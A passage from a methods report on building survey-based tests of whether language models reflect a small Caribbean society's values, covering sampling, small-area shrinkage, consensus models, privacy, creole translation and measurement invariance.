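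Low precision is a bigger drawback. In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (2010), Goel and Salganik simulated sampling from 85 known networks and concluded that the method as then practised might not be suitable for key parts of public health surveillance. According to the review *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*, they found that the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of simple random sampling and that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow. With that variance, 500 recruits give the same precision as 50 to 100 independent interviews, and the margin of error for the Haitian migrants would be ±10 to ±14 points.

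*Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling* (McCreesh, Frost and colleagues, 2012) tested the method on a population for which complete data existed, 2,402 male heads of household in rural Uganda. The sample was generally representative, but where it was biased, the statistical adjustments failed to reduce the bias. Migrants who fear deportation would be harder to sample than these men, who were not hiding. Recruitment by coupon is therefore a reasonable way to hear from people whom no other method reaches, but the resulting percentages can reveal only large errors in a language model's answers.

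### Borrowing strength

When a sample is too small and there is no money for more interviews, statisticians can "borrow strength" by combining the few answers they have with information from other groups or places.

Multilevel regression with poststratification estimates a group's views partly from the answers of other groups in the same population. Political scientists first used it to estimate opinion in individual American states from national polls. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) describes its two steps. A regression model first estimates the average answer in each cell, a combination of traits such as sex, age and home language. The analyst then averages these estimates, weighting each by the cell's size in the population, usually taken from a census.

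The regression stabilises small cells by shrinkage, which pulls a cell's own average towards a prediction. In Si's simplified version, the estimate for cell $j$ is

$$\tilde{\theta}_j = \frac{\bar{y}_j + \delta_j \hat{\mu}_j}{1 + \delta_j}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j \sigma_\theta^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_j$ is the average answer of the cell's $n_j$ respondents and $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the regression's prediction from the cell's traits. The variance of answers within the cell is $\sigma_j^2$, and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the cells' true averages around their predictions.

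Suppose the island's survey includes eight English-speaking women over 60, two of whom (25%) choose obedience, while the regression predicts 40%. If $\sigma_j^2$ is 2,400 and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is 100, both in squared percentage points, then $\delta_j$ is 3, so the prediction gets three times as much weight as the eight answers. The estimate is (25 + 3 × 40)/4, or about 36%. With 80 respondents and the same 25%, it would be about 28%. If the census counts 2,400 such women, the estimate for their cell gets 3% of the weight in the national figure.

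In Si's simulations, the method outperformed the alternatives mainly for subgroups with few respondents. But *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) points out that poststratification depends on the quality of the population counts and on respondents being representative of their cell. If an island's census never asked about home language, poststratification could not correct for language there. And if the creole speakers who agree to an interview differ from those who decline, weighting their cell correctly does not remove the error.

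The Fay–Herriot model applies the same kind of shrinkage to whole places. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot developed it in 1979 to estimate incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 people, and *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) calls it a pioneering extension of earlier work on shrinkage. It requires only one survey figure per place, together with that figure's sampling variance. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, write the estimate for place $i$ as

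$$\tilde{\theta}_i = \gamma_i y_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,x_i^{\top}\beta, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{A}{A + D_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the place's own survey figure and $x_i^{\top}\beta$ is the figure that a regression across all the places predicts from traits such as income or religion. $D_i$ is the sampling variance of the survey figure, and $A$ is the variance of the places' true figures around their predictions. The smaller the survey, the larger $D_i$ becomes and the more the prediction counts.

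In the case from the end of the previous section, 50% of the islanders but 72% of their neighbours would choose obedience. A survey of 100 islanders finds exactly 50%, with a standard error of 5 points, so $D_i$ is 25. The regression predicts 72%. If true figures typically lie about 5 points from their predictions, $A$ is also 25 and $\gamma_i$ is one half. The estimate is then 61%, which is 11 points too high. The leading term of its standard error, $\sqrt{AD_i/(A+D_i)}$, is only 3.5 points, so the estimate looks more precise than the survey. Its 95% interval runs from 54% to 68% and excludes the true value of 50%.

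A test that uses this estimate as its reference can rank the less accurate language model higher. Of the two models in that case, one predicted 52% for the island and the other predicted 72% for every Caribbean society, so their true errors are 2 and 22 points. The table shows the errors a tester would record using the shrunken estimate if each survey found exactly 50%.

| Islanders interviewed | Weight on their answers | Estimate | Error of the model that predicts 52% | Error of the model that predicts 72% |
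|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 52% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 0.50 | 61% | 9 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 0.33 | 65% | 13 points | 7 points |

With 100 interviews the two models score nearly the same, and with 50 the less informed one scores higher. Shrinkage has moved the island's reference values towards those of its neighbours, so any model that treats the island as a typical Caribbean society scores better. A test of whether a model reflects a particular society depends largely on how that society differs from others, and shrinkage removes that information.

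There is a good case for shrinkage because most places are not exceptional. If islands typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, one that differs by 22 is very unusual, and using neighbours' figures reduces the average error for the others. Shrinkage assumes that people in places with similar profiles hold similar opinions. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) states this assumption for traits such as the share of voters over 65. But two islands with the same ages and incomes may have different churches and political histories. With survey data from only about eight Caribbean countries, a tester could barely estimate $A$, let alone check the assumption.

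Bhadra and Polson trace the difficulty to the formula itself. For a given $D_i$, the standard model shrinks every place by the same fraction, whether its figure is unusual because the place is different or because the sample was unlucky. They study an alternative called the horseshoe prior, which gives each place its own scale, so that most places shrink heavily and a few hardly at all. When the survey figure lies far from the prediction, the estimate is approximately

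$$y_i - \frac{2D_i}{y_i - x_i^{\top}\beta}$$

For the survey of 100 islanders, this gives 50 + 50/22, or about 52%, instead of 61%. The approximation holds only for differences that are large relative to the sampling error, so ten interviews would not be enough to show that an island is exceptional. When Bhadra and Polson analysed data on lip cancer in Scottish districts, a method that smooths between neighbouring districts was better at predicting districts left out of the analysis, while the horseshoe identified the exceptional ones.

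For a test, the plain survey figure is usually the better reference, even with its wide margin. The survey of 100 islanders gives 50% ± 10 points, which is consistent with the model that predicts 52% and rules out the one that predicts 72%. Shrinking one age group's estimate towards another's within the island is less risky, because the information still comes from islanders. But it makes the groups look more alike than they are, so a tester looking for flattening should check the results against the raw answers.

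### When a few informants are enough

Some questions about a society are not about shares at all. If the ministry wants to know whether a chat assistant's advice on greeting an elderly neighbour fits local custom, it needs to find out what the custom is, and a handful of well-informed people may be able to tell it. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, worked out how many. Their model assumes that each question has one culturally correct answer. Informant $i$ knows it with probability $D_i$, called the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses among the $L$ options. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

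$$P(\text{match}) = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

A researcher who doesn't know the correct answers can still count how often two people agree and use that to solve for the product of their competences, $D_i D_j$. In one of the paper's examples, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40 true–false questions, a match rate of 0.85, which gives a product of 0.70. The researcher can't separate the two competences using one pair, but three or more informants provide enough pairs to estimate everyone's. The researcher then works out the most probable answer to each question, giving more weight to the more competent informants.

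Romney and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, where they could look up the answers. They gave 40 true–false questions to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. Competence estimated from the students' agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from their actual scores. The method got every question right except one, because most of the students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Shared mistakes like this would be less of a problem for customs, since a greeting that everyone in a society believes to be polite is polite there. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, the method still classified 37 of the 40 questions correctly.

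If average competence is 0.7, nine informants have at least a 95% chance of settling a true–false question at a confidence level of 0.99. If average competence is 0.5, it takes 23. Such small samples are enough because the researcher is only choosing between two answers. Nine people would be too few to estimate what share of islanders choose obedience, because the margin of error would be about ±33 points.

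The cultural consensus model fails where people disagree about the answer itself rather than differ in how well they know it. Romney and colleagues included a check for this. If there is a single set of correct answers, one factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement, and every informant should be positively related to it. They applied the check to interviews about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. On whether a disease is contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. On whether it needs a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first. Removing those 11 did not help, and the researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent shared belief about hot and cold remedies.

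Questions about values can fail in the same way. If 70% of islanders choose obedience, a researcher who applies the model will get obedience as the correct answer and treat the other 30% as ignorant of their own culture. For a yes-or-no question, a 70% chance of giving the "correct" answer implies a competence of only 0.4, below the lowest level for which Romney and colleagues give sample sizes. English speakers who consistently reject the majority's answer would have negative competence, which the model does not allow. The paper states that the questions must concern shared beliefs rather than personal preferences, so applying the model to divided values is a misuse of it.

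*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) presents a version that relaxes the assumption of a single answer and can find several incompatible consensuses among subsets of respondents. On the island, it might separate creole speakers from English speakers without data on anyone's language, although it would need more than nine respondents.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use the strength of the first factor to measure how far people agree. They compared World Values Survey answers from ten countries with 60 sets of answers per country from ten older language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On religious values, the models' consensus matched the human consensus on at least 80% of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people did, with the first factor explaining about 17 percentage points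 more of the variance. On happiness and well-being, in the five countries with the least ethnic diversity, the first factor explained about 30 points less of the variance among models than among people.

The result suggests that a model can get a society's typical answer right and still misrepresent how much its people agree. But the 60 sets of answers come from different models and prompts, so agreement among them doesn't measure how much a single model's answers would vary if it played many islanders. The consensus answer is also a weighted average that Pothugunta and Lalor round to the nearest option. If half a country chose 1 on a scale of 1 to 4 and half chose 4, the average would be 2.5, an opinion nobody in the country holds.

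### Re-identification and control of the data

Survey organisations often publish individual records without names so that others can reuse them. On a small island, the traits in a record can be enough to identify someone. For example, a record might describe a woman aged 45 to 49 who lives in a particular village, speaks English at home and works as a teacher. The table shows the estimated number of the island's 80,000 adults who match as each trait is added, assuming that the traits are independent.

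| Trait | Share of adults with it | Adults who match so far |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 40,000 |
| Aged 45 to 49 | 1 in 12 | 3,333 |
| Lives in one of 100 equally large villages | 1 in 100 | 33 |
| Speaks English at home | 1 in 4 | 8 |
| Teacher | 1 in 20 | 0.4 |

An expected count below one means that if the record exists, it probably belongs to only one person. In a country with 200 million adults and 100 equally populous regions, about 1,000 people would match the same description. The islander's neighbours may also remember that an interviewer visited her, and they could then look up what she said about her religion, the government, or whether she would mind living next door to a gay couple. For Haitian migrants without papers, being identified could lead to deportation.

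Leaving out names therefore does not protect people here. The Dominican coupon studies recorded no identifying information and linked each person's coupons, questionnaire and blood tests by a study number, but in any such study the recruiters know whom they recruited. Publishing wider age bands, and districts instead of villages, helps. With four age bands and five districts, the expected count in the example rises to 25. But a tester needs the finer details to see whether a model flattens the differences between groups, and deleting every small group would repeat the exclusions described in the previous section.

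A safer arrangement is to keep the records on the island, perhaps at the statistics office or a university. Testers would submit a model's predictions and receive only scores. Keeping the answers off the internet would also make developers less likely to train on them by accident, so the test would stay useful for longer. The institution would have to limit how often anyone can submit, because someone could work out a small group's answers by changing the prediction for that group and seeing how the score changes.

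Somebody also has to decide who may use the records and for what. For data about Indigenous peoples, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They respond to a long history of outsiders collecting data about communities and giving them no say in how it was used. They were also meant to complement the open data movement, which mostly aims to make data easy to find and reuse. On the island, the principles would give islanders a say in which questions the survey asks and whether a company may train a model on the answers. They would also require the test to benefit the islanders, for example by giving the ministry results it can use when choosing a chat assistant.

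Community control can conflict with independent checking. A local body might block publication of an embarrassing result, such as widespread hostility to gay neighbours, or refuse access to a researcher who suspects that the sample was poor. Agreeing before the fieldwork to publish the overall percentages whatever they show would solve part of this problem, and outside auditors could inspect the records on the island. Deciding who should speak for the community is harder. The ministry may be a reasonable choice for the island's citizens, but not for the Haitian migrants if another department of the same government can deport them. The migrants might prefer that a church or a migrants' association hold their records, or that no records be kept.

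## Writing and translating the questions for creole and minority-language speakers

The ministry can take its questions from an existing survey, such as the World Values Survey, or write new ones with islanders' help. Existing questions allow comparison with other societies, so a tester can check whether a model does better than a guess taken from a neighbour's survey. Local questions can cover values that the designers of an international survey overlooked, and a model cannot have memorised the answers if nobody has published them.

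The list of children's qualities that the World Values Survey showed respondents in Trinidad and Tobago in 2006 left out good manners. A country cannot add such an option on its own because, according to IHSN, the survey's executive committee has to approve any change to the common questionnaire.

A survey can combine translated questions with ones written in the local language. *A validation study of the Zanmi Lasante Depression Symptom Inventory (ZLDSI)* describes research with young people in Haiti that used both a depression scale originally written in Haitian Creole and a standard 20-question scale that the researchers had translated from English. The island's ministry could likewise import some questions unchanged for comparison and add others that islanders had helped to write.

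Free listing is a simple way to find topics for the local questions. An interviewer asks something open, such as what a child should learn at home, and writes down everything the person names, in order. After a few dozen interviews, the researcher works out how many people named each item and how early they did so. A common summary is Smith's salience index:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L_i - r_i + 1}{L_i}$$

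Here $N$ is the number of people, $L_i$ is the length of person $i$'s list and $r_i$ is the item's position in it. Anyone who doesn't name the item contributes zero. Suppose one islander lists manners, prayer and obedience, another lists obedience and manners, and a third lists hard work, prayer, sharing and manners. Manners scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58, and obedience scores (1/3 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.44. A few dozen lists like these would give the researcher good reason to ask about manners in the survey. But the index only measures what comes to mind, and people may not mention a value that everyone around them takes for granted.

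### Translation and its checks

*Towards a comprehensive, person-centred assessment of health literacy* describes a typical procedure for translating an imported questionnaire, here from English into Dutch. Two translators worked independently, each with a note on the purpose of every question. A panel that included researchers, lay people and one of the questionnaire's developers reconciled the two versions. A third translator put the agreed version back into English, and the researchers tested the agreed version in 15 interviews. The notes are especially useful for a creole, because translators who know what a question is for can drop an English idiom and still ask about the same thing.

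Back-translation, in which the third translator puts the text back into its original language, catches omissions and plain errors. It also lets people check a translation into a language they don't read. But it can miss a bad translation. If a translator puts an English idiom into creole word for word, another bilingual translator will recognise the idiom and restore it. The two English texts will then match, even though a creole speaker with little English may not understand the question.

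Respondents rarely point out such problems. In a chapter of Sha and Gabel's *The Essential Role of Language in Survey Research* (2020), Kapousouz, Johnson and Holbrook examined interviews in English, Spanish and Korean that included deliberately faulty questions. Few people in any of the languages asked for clarification. Oyserman and Schwarz explain in the book's foreword that respondents tend to settle on a meaning that makes sense to them and answer that. Their answers can therefore look ordinary to the researcher even when they have understood a different question from the one intended.

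In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks a respondent to explain how they understood a question. A handful of people is enough to find misunderstandings. *Measuring General Health Literacy in Haitian Immigrant Adults* describes 15- to 20-minute interviews with seven Haitian Creole speakers, chosen to vary in age, sex and education. Participants thought aloud, restated questions in their own words, and said whether anything seemed irrelevant to their lives and whether the answer options made sense.

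*Cultural adaptation of the person-centered maternity care scale at governmental health facilities* describes a similar exercise in Cambodia, which found 14 problems in 31 translated questions about maternity care. Twelve concerned comprehension, and six of those required cultural adaptation. For example, a question about whether staff had introduced themselves needed an explanation that this could mean giving their name or profession.

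Questions with local origins need the same check. *Development of a Child-Informed Measure of Subjective Well-Being* reports that researchers drew on children's input before testing their questions in Kenya and Guatemala. The negative wording of two statements about unequal treatment still confused children interviewed in Guatemala.

### What is particular to creoles

In much of the Caribbean, people use one language for school, courts and official forms and another at home, which linguists call diglossia. A translator who learned to write formally in English or French may produce creole that sounds like a government notice. The World Values Survey team in Haiti had this problem. After its 2015–16 fieldwork, the team filled in the survey's standard *Methodological questionnaire* (2010) and reported 210 trial interviews around Port-au-Prince. Several translations were too complicated for people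 to understand, so the team simplified them.

Where a creole took most of its vocabulary from the official language, there may be no clear line between the two. A Jamaican can say "mi a nyam", "mi eatin" or "I'm eating", and many people move along this continuum depending on whom they are talking to. Translators have to choose a point on it. A version close to English may seem stiff, and one far from it may seem rustic or even mocking when a stranger from the capital reads it out. The invented island's creole is based on French, and people there switch between two distinct languages, but translators still have to decide how many English loanwords to accept.

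Spelling is often unsettled too. Haitian Creole has had an official spelling since 1979, yet LAPOP's *AmericasBarometer 2023 Haiti Questionnaire* (2023) contains five spellings of the expression for "now" (*kounye a*, *konnye a*, *koulye a*, *kounya* and *kounyea*). Inconsistent spelling hardly matters when an interviewer reads a question aloud, but it could matter when a tester types it into a model. It also makes written answers harder to score. When Clervilsson and Guo measured how varied a model's answers in Haitian Creole were, the model often spelled the same name in different ways, which probably made its answers look more varied than they were.

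Many creole words resemble a word in the lexifier but mean something else. In Haitian Creole, *moun* means "person" and comes from the French *monde*, "world", while *bagay* means "thing" and comes from *bagage*, "luggage". LAPOP's question about whether a police officer had asked for a bribe uses the word *woulman*. A reader who guessed from the French *roulement*, "rolling", would not realise the question was about corruption. Clervilsson and Guo found French interfering with models' output in Haitian Creole, so a model could plausibly make a similar mistake.

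Because people mostly speak creole and seldom read it, a printed card of answer options may not help them much. Interviewers can read the options aloud, but they need to use the same words every time. *Prevalence and associated factors of anxiety and depression among patients with wounds* describes a survey in rural Côte d'Ivoire in which interviewers translated a French questionnaire aloud into Baoulé and Malinké. They agreed on the wording during training and were told not to paraphrase. The researchers could not afford a formal back-translation, so they tested the questions on 50 people instead. Without an agreed wording, researchers could mistake differences between interviewers for differences between villages. Nguyen (2026) found that the interviewer noticeably affected answers in a multilingual survey, including answers about attitudes. On the island, an audio recording of each question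 would be a cheap way to keep the wording constant.

### One question in Haitian Creole

Some imported questions can be translated into creole almost word for word. LAPOP's Haitian questionnaire, for example, includes the statement "Demokrasi kapab genyen pwoblèm men li pi bon pase nenpòt kèk lòt fòm gouvènman" ("Democracy can have problems, but it is better than any other form of government"). The only word that might mislead a French reader is *pase*, which comes from the verb for "to pass" but here means "than". Even with a translation this close, respondents can have different ideas of what a democracy is.

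Other questions change in translation. In the World Values Survey, interviewers read out short descriptions of people and ask respondents how similar they are to each. One describes someone who thinks it is important to have a good time and "spoil" themselves. The Haitian team found that most Haitians did not understand the idea of spoiling oneself, so it used "buy things that you don't really need" instead. The team also had trouble with two questions about whether an action is ever justifiable.

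| English question | Problem in Haiti | Solution in Creole | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiling oneself | Most people did not understand the idea | Buying things one doesn't really need | From enjoyment to spending |
| Euthanasia | Most people did not know the concept | Helping a person with a fatal illness to kill themselves | A doctor's act becomes help with suicide |
| Avoiding a fare on public transport | The concept did not translate well | None | The team does not trust the answers |

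The Creole version of the first question describes buying something unnecessary, which is wasteful by definition, so it carries a judgement that the English version lacks. It also describes something that takes money, whereas people can spoil themselves for free with an afternoon in bed or a long bath. A poor respondent who answers "not like me" may be describing their income rather than their values.

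Readers cannot detect this change from the published figures. IHSN gives a Haitian average of 4.00 on a scale from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not at all like me"), and its *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021) gives a US average of 4.05. The difference is about one standard error, but the two populations answered different questions, so the similar averages may be a coincidence rather than evidence that Haitians and Americans feel the same about self-indulgence. Haitian answers were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.67 compared with 1.31 for American answers.

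This can distort a test of a language model. The catalogue entry for the Haitian data shows the English wording, which includes "spoil". A tester who copies it into a prompt will compare the model's answers about spoiling oneself with Haitians' answers about unnecessary purchases. To avoid this, testers need the questionnaire the interviewers used, and they should drop questions that the survey's own team distrusts. Even with faithful wording, they would have to run the statistical comparability tests described in the next section.

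### Does the interview language change the answers?

Surveys typically let respondents choose their language, as Peytcheva (2020) notes in *The effect of language of survey administration on the response formation process*. People who answer in creole usually differ from people who answer in English, for example in education or place of residence, so a gap between the two groups' answers could come from the people or from the language. To separate these causes, researchers have to assign the language at random among people who speak both.

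In *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, Rhee and Yang (2023) tested whether the language of a survey affects people's answers in Kenya, where English and Swahili are both official. They recruited 1,549 people from an online panel in December 2021 and January 2022 and gave each the same survey in one of the two languages. English is the language of law and most newspapers in Kenya, while people associate Swahili with the market and informal talk. Respondents surveyed in English scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on political knowledge questions than those surveyed in Swahili. They also reported 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations more participation in formal politics, such as voting and attending meetings, but less participation in protests.

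For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations is about 6 to 11 percentage points. That is as large as many of the errors a tester would want to detect in a model. However, the language made no measurable difference to whether people identified more as Kenyan or as members of their ethnic group.

Rhee and Yang suggest two explanations. The first is that people recall information more easily in the language in which they learned it. The second is that people may infer from the language who is asking and which answer that person would like. The first better fits the finding that effects on knowledge and participation appeared only among people with good English. The second seems to apply to some sensitive questions, since people answering in English were less likely to say that their ethnic group was worse off or treated unfairly.

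The Kenyan study is only indirect evidence for the Caribbean. Its participants had internet access and were disproportionately young, male and from the area around Nairobi. Swahili is also taught in schools and has a standard spelling, unlike many creoles. But the Caribbean, like Kenya, uses different languages for official and everyday purposes, and people in the region associate the two with different kinds of speakers.

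In late 2005, 100 university staff and students surveyed 1,000 adults in markets and shopping areas across Jamaica over a single weekend, according to the Jamaican Language Unit's *Previous Surveys*. *Results Language Attitude Survey of Jamaica* reports that 57% of respondents considered English speakers more intelligent than speakers of Jamaican Creole, and 61.7% considered them more educated. Respondents more often chose Jamaican Creole speakers as the friendlier (39.8%) and more helpful (37%) group. An interviewer who opens in English may therefore prompt people to give answers that sound educated, though the survey did not test this.

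The same survey found that 68.5% wanted Jamaican to become an official language alongside English. 78.6% said they spoke both languages, 10.9% only English and 10.5% only Jamaican. If these figures are right, interviewing only in English would leave out about one in ten Jamaican adults. The true share may be higher, because people who associate English with intelligence have a reason to exaggerate how well they speak it to a university student. People who seldom visit a market or a shopping street had little chance of taking part, although the Language Unit calls the sample representative.

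Whether Caribbean surveys use creole depends largely on the country. In Haiti they generally do. The World Values Survey team translated its entire questionnaire into Creole, and Creole is the only interview language listed in LAPOP's questionnaires for 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2023. The Haitian organisation Policité also used Creole for the 31 questions of its January 2024 civic survey, reported in *Assessment of Citizen Needs and Understanding of the Political System*. In Saint Lucia, LAPOP's interviewers worked in English. The Jamaican Language Unit does not state which language its interviewers used.

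The invented island could run a small version of the Kenyan experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 390 bilingual islanders answering in each language. The ministry would still have to decide which set of answers counts as the islanders' values, because people may sincerely answer differently in the two languages. Since the chat assistant is for parents, the best choice is probably the answers given in the language they would use to talk to it about their children.

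### A locally built test from Sri Lanka

For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) used a local survey to build training data and a test. They started with 51 candidate values. Most came from international questionnaires, including the World Values Survey, and 15 came from chatbots asked to search the internet for Sri Lankan values. They then put 41 main questions online in Sinhala, Tamil and English for 30 days, aiming for 385 respondents and getting 205 volunteers. More than half of those who answered supported each of 40 values, from respect for elders (97.4%) to equality (52.5%).

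The training data came from 73,068 English-language news records, which a language model searched for situations that matched a value. A model then turned the matches into about 150,000 short examples, each with an explanation of how the situation supported the value, and Google Translate translated them into Sinhala. The test has 1,000 items, about half of them adapted from Sri Lankan school examinations and the rest written by a model and checked by Sri Lankan students. Each item has a question and two statements, and the task is to judge whether one, both or neither of the statements is justifiable.

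Training raised some models' scores but lowered another's. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, improved from 61% correct to 86%, though part of this gain came from learning the answer format, since 18% of its earlier answers were invalid. Aya-Expanse-8B fell from 73% to 57%. Among models without this training, Gemma-4-31B scored 95%, while Command-R scored 71% in English and only 29% in Sinhala. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

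A high score may have little to do with Sri Lanka. In one item, a colleague is spreading false rumours about you, and the options are to spread one in return or to talk to him calmly. Most people anywhere would choose to talk. Muthugala and colleagues say they are testing how models apply widely shared values in a Sri Lankan setting. They also report that it made little difference whether they asked for a Sri Lankan or a universal judgement. The low scores in Sinhala therefore probably reflect the models' weak Sinhala more than foreign values.

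The survey results also depended heavily on wording. Accountability had 92% support but anti-corruption only 8%, non-violence had 91% but peace 32%, and democracy had 11%. It is hard to believe that Sri Lankans care about accountability but don't mind corruption. Many people called "political freedom" unimportant when asked about it directly, but more supported it when the question described a situation. Muthugala and colleagues suspect that the term was unfamiliar. Cognitive interviews could have shown whether the other values scored low for a similar reason, before the majority rule removed them.

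The majority rule also hides disagreement. Respect for elders and equality both count as Sri Lankan values, although almost half of the respondents did not endorse equality. Because respondents could endorse as many values as they liked, the list doesn't show their priorities the way the card of children's qualities does.

A minority's values can be left out of the results entirely. If every English speaker on the invented island endorses a value but only 30% of creole speakers do, its overall support is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 100 = 47.5%, so it doesn't count as an island value. A value that 70% of creole speakers and no English speakers endorse gets 52.5% and does count. In the Sri Lankan survey, 162 of the 205 respondents were Sinhalese and three were Burghers, a small community of partly European descent. Tamil speakers could take the survey in their own language, but the training data and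 the test exist only in Sinhala and English.

The cut-off itself is imprecise. Muthugala and colleagues report margins of error at 85% confidence, which are narrower than the usual 95% margins. At 95%, the margin is about ±7 points for both justice, which made the cut with 52.7% support, and community, which missed it with 46.9%. Either could be on the wrong side of the line even if the volunteers had been a random sample. The researchers also applied the rule inconsistently, because the item about the colleague's rumours tests peace, which only 32% had endorsed.

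For a community with a hundredth of Sri Lanka's population, about 218,000 people, most of the inputs would be smaller, but the required sample would be just as large.

| Input | Sri Lanka | A community a hundredth the size, in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents needed to meet the same target | 385 | 384 |
| Online volunteers | 205 | 2 |
| News records | 73,068 | 731 |
| Training examples | About 150,000 | About 1,500 |

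The invented island has only half that many people, and its newspapers and school examinations are in English. Chatbots would also be a poor source of candidate values, because the island's written record is thin and they might offer values taken from a neighbouring society or a tourist brochure. Using them would also be circular, since the test is meant to measure what models get wrong about the island. Free listing would avoid both problems. The ministry could then leave out the training data and have creole speakers write a few dozen test questions by hand, much as native speakers wrote most of Clervilsson and Guo's prompts from scratch.

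## Checking that survey answers mean the same thing across societies

People in two societies can hold the same values and still answer a well-translated question differently. In one society, people may avoid the ends of a rating scale or agree with an interviewer out of politeness. A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Researchers can test for this before comparing societies, and value questionnaires often fail the strictest version of the test.

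### The measurement model

Nobody can observe directly how much a person values tradition. Researchers therefore ask several questions about it and treat the answers as signs of a hidden quantity, which they call a latent variable or factor. For one person's answer to one question, the usual model is

$$y = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the recorded answer, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and $\eta$ is the person's position on the latent value. The loading $\lambda$ is how many scale points the expected answer rises when $\eta$ rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer of someone whose $\eta$ is zero. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misheard word, and averages zero. Each question has its own loading and intercept.

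Suppose people in societies A and B value tradition equally, with an average $\eta$ of zero in both. A question about tradition has a loading of 0.8 in both places, but its intercept is 3.0 in A and 3.5 in B. The average answers are then 3.0 and 3.5, and the gap comes entirely from how people use the scale. A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would wrongly conclude that people in B are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 units higher on the value, which is a large difference if one unit is a standard deviation.

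Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes what each level allows.

| Level | What has to be the same in every society | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | No numbers yet |
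| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as whether people who value tradition are more religious |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the value |

Temperature scales illustrate the difference between metric and scalar invariance. A rise of ten degrees is the same on the Celsius and Kelvin scales, but the readings for any one room differ by 273. Someone with a Celsius thermometer in one room and a Kelvin thermometer in another could compare how fast the rooms were warming, but couldn't tell which was hotter without knowing the 273-degree difference between the scales.

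### How the test works

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. If two questions measure the same value, the model implies that their answers vary together, with a covariance of $\lambda_1\lambda_2\,\text{Var}(\eta)$. Software searches for the loadings and intercepts that best reproduce the averages, variances and covariances in the data. Researchers first let the loadings and intercepts differ between societies, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts too. If either constraint makes the model fit the data much worse, invariance fails at that level.

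Several indices measure how well the model fits. For a perfect fit, the comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 and two measures of misfit, RMSEA and SRMR, are 0. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), whose results appear below, accept a basic model if CFI is at least 0.90, RMSEA at most 0.08 and SRMR at most 0.06. For the later steps, most researchers use limits that Fang Fang Chen proposed in 2007. Metric invariance fails if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR rises by more than 0.03. The limits for scalar invariance are the same except that SRMR may rise by only 0.01. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* notes that Chen's simulations had only two groups, and that other researchers have proposed looser limits for surveys of more than ten countries.

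The number of questions also matters. Three questions provide three variances and three covariances. Once the researcher has fixed the unit of $\eta$, the three loadings and three error variances must be estimated from these six numbers. As *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* notes, such a model fits perfectly by definition, so its configural invariance cannot be tested. If the ministry on the invented island wants to run this test, it should ask at least four questions about each value or analyse several values together.

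The test cannot detect a shift that affects all the questions in proportion to their loadings. If politeness raises every intercept in society B by $\lambda c$, the data look exactly as they would if people there were $c$ units higher on the value. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, found an example in the European Social Survey. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries switched from interviewers to self-completed questionnaires. Expressed trust in these countries was much lower in that round than in the rounds before and after. Yet Bratt's invariance test, which used a method described below, flagged only 6.9% of the loadings and thresholds for social trust in that round, compared with 7.6% in the previous round and 11.4% in the next.

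Bratt's example contradicts the claim in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) that invariance "simply guarantees" that measures are comparable. The island could have the same problem if it used interviewers while its neighbour surveyed people online.

### What tests on human data have found

Many benchmarks for language models use the World Values Survey, so its comparability across societies matters most here. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed its questions into several indices, including the two scales of the cultural map on which Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested those two scales and two newer indices on all the survey's data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the indices are mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few rich Western societies.

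That account of Alemán and Woods's work comes from Sokolov (2018). His paper, *The Index of Emancipative Values*, also describes the work's limits. Alemán and Woods used a simplified structure and 11 of the 12 questions in Welzel's index of emancipative values, which measures how strongly people want to live free from domination. They tested invariance across only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and three of those four had data from just one country.

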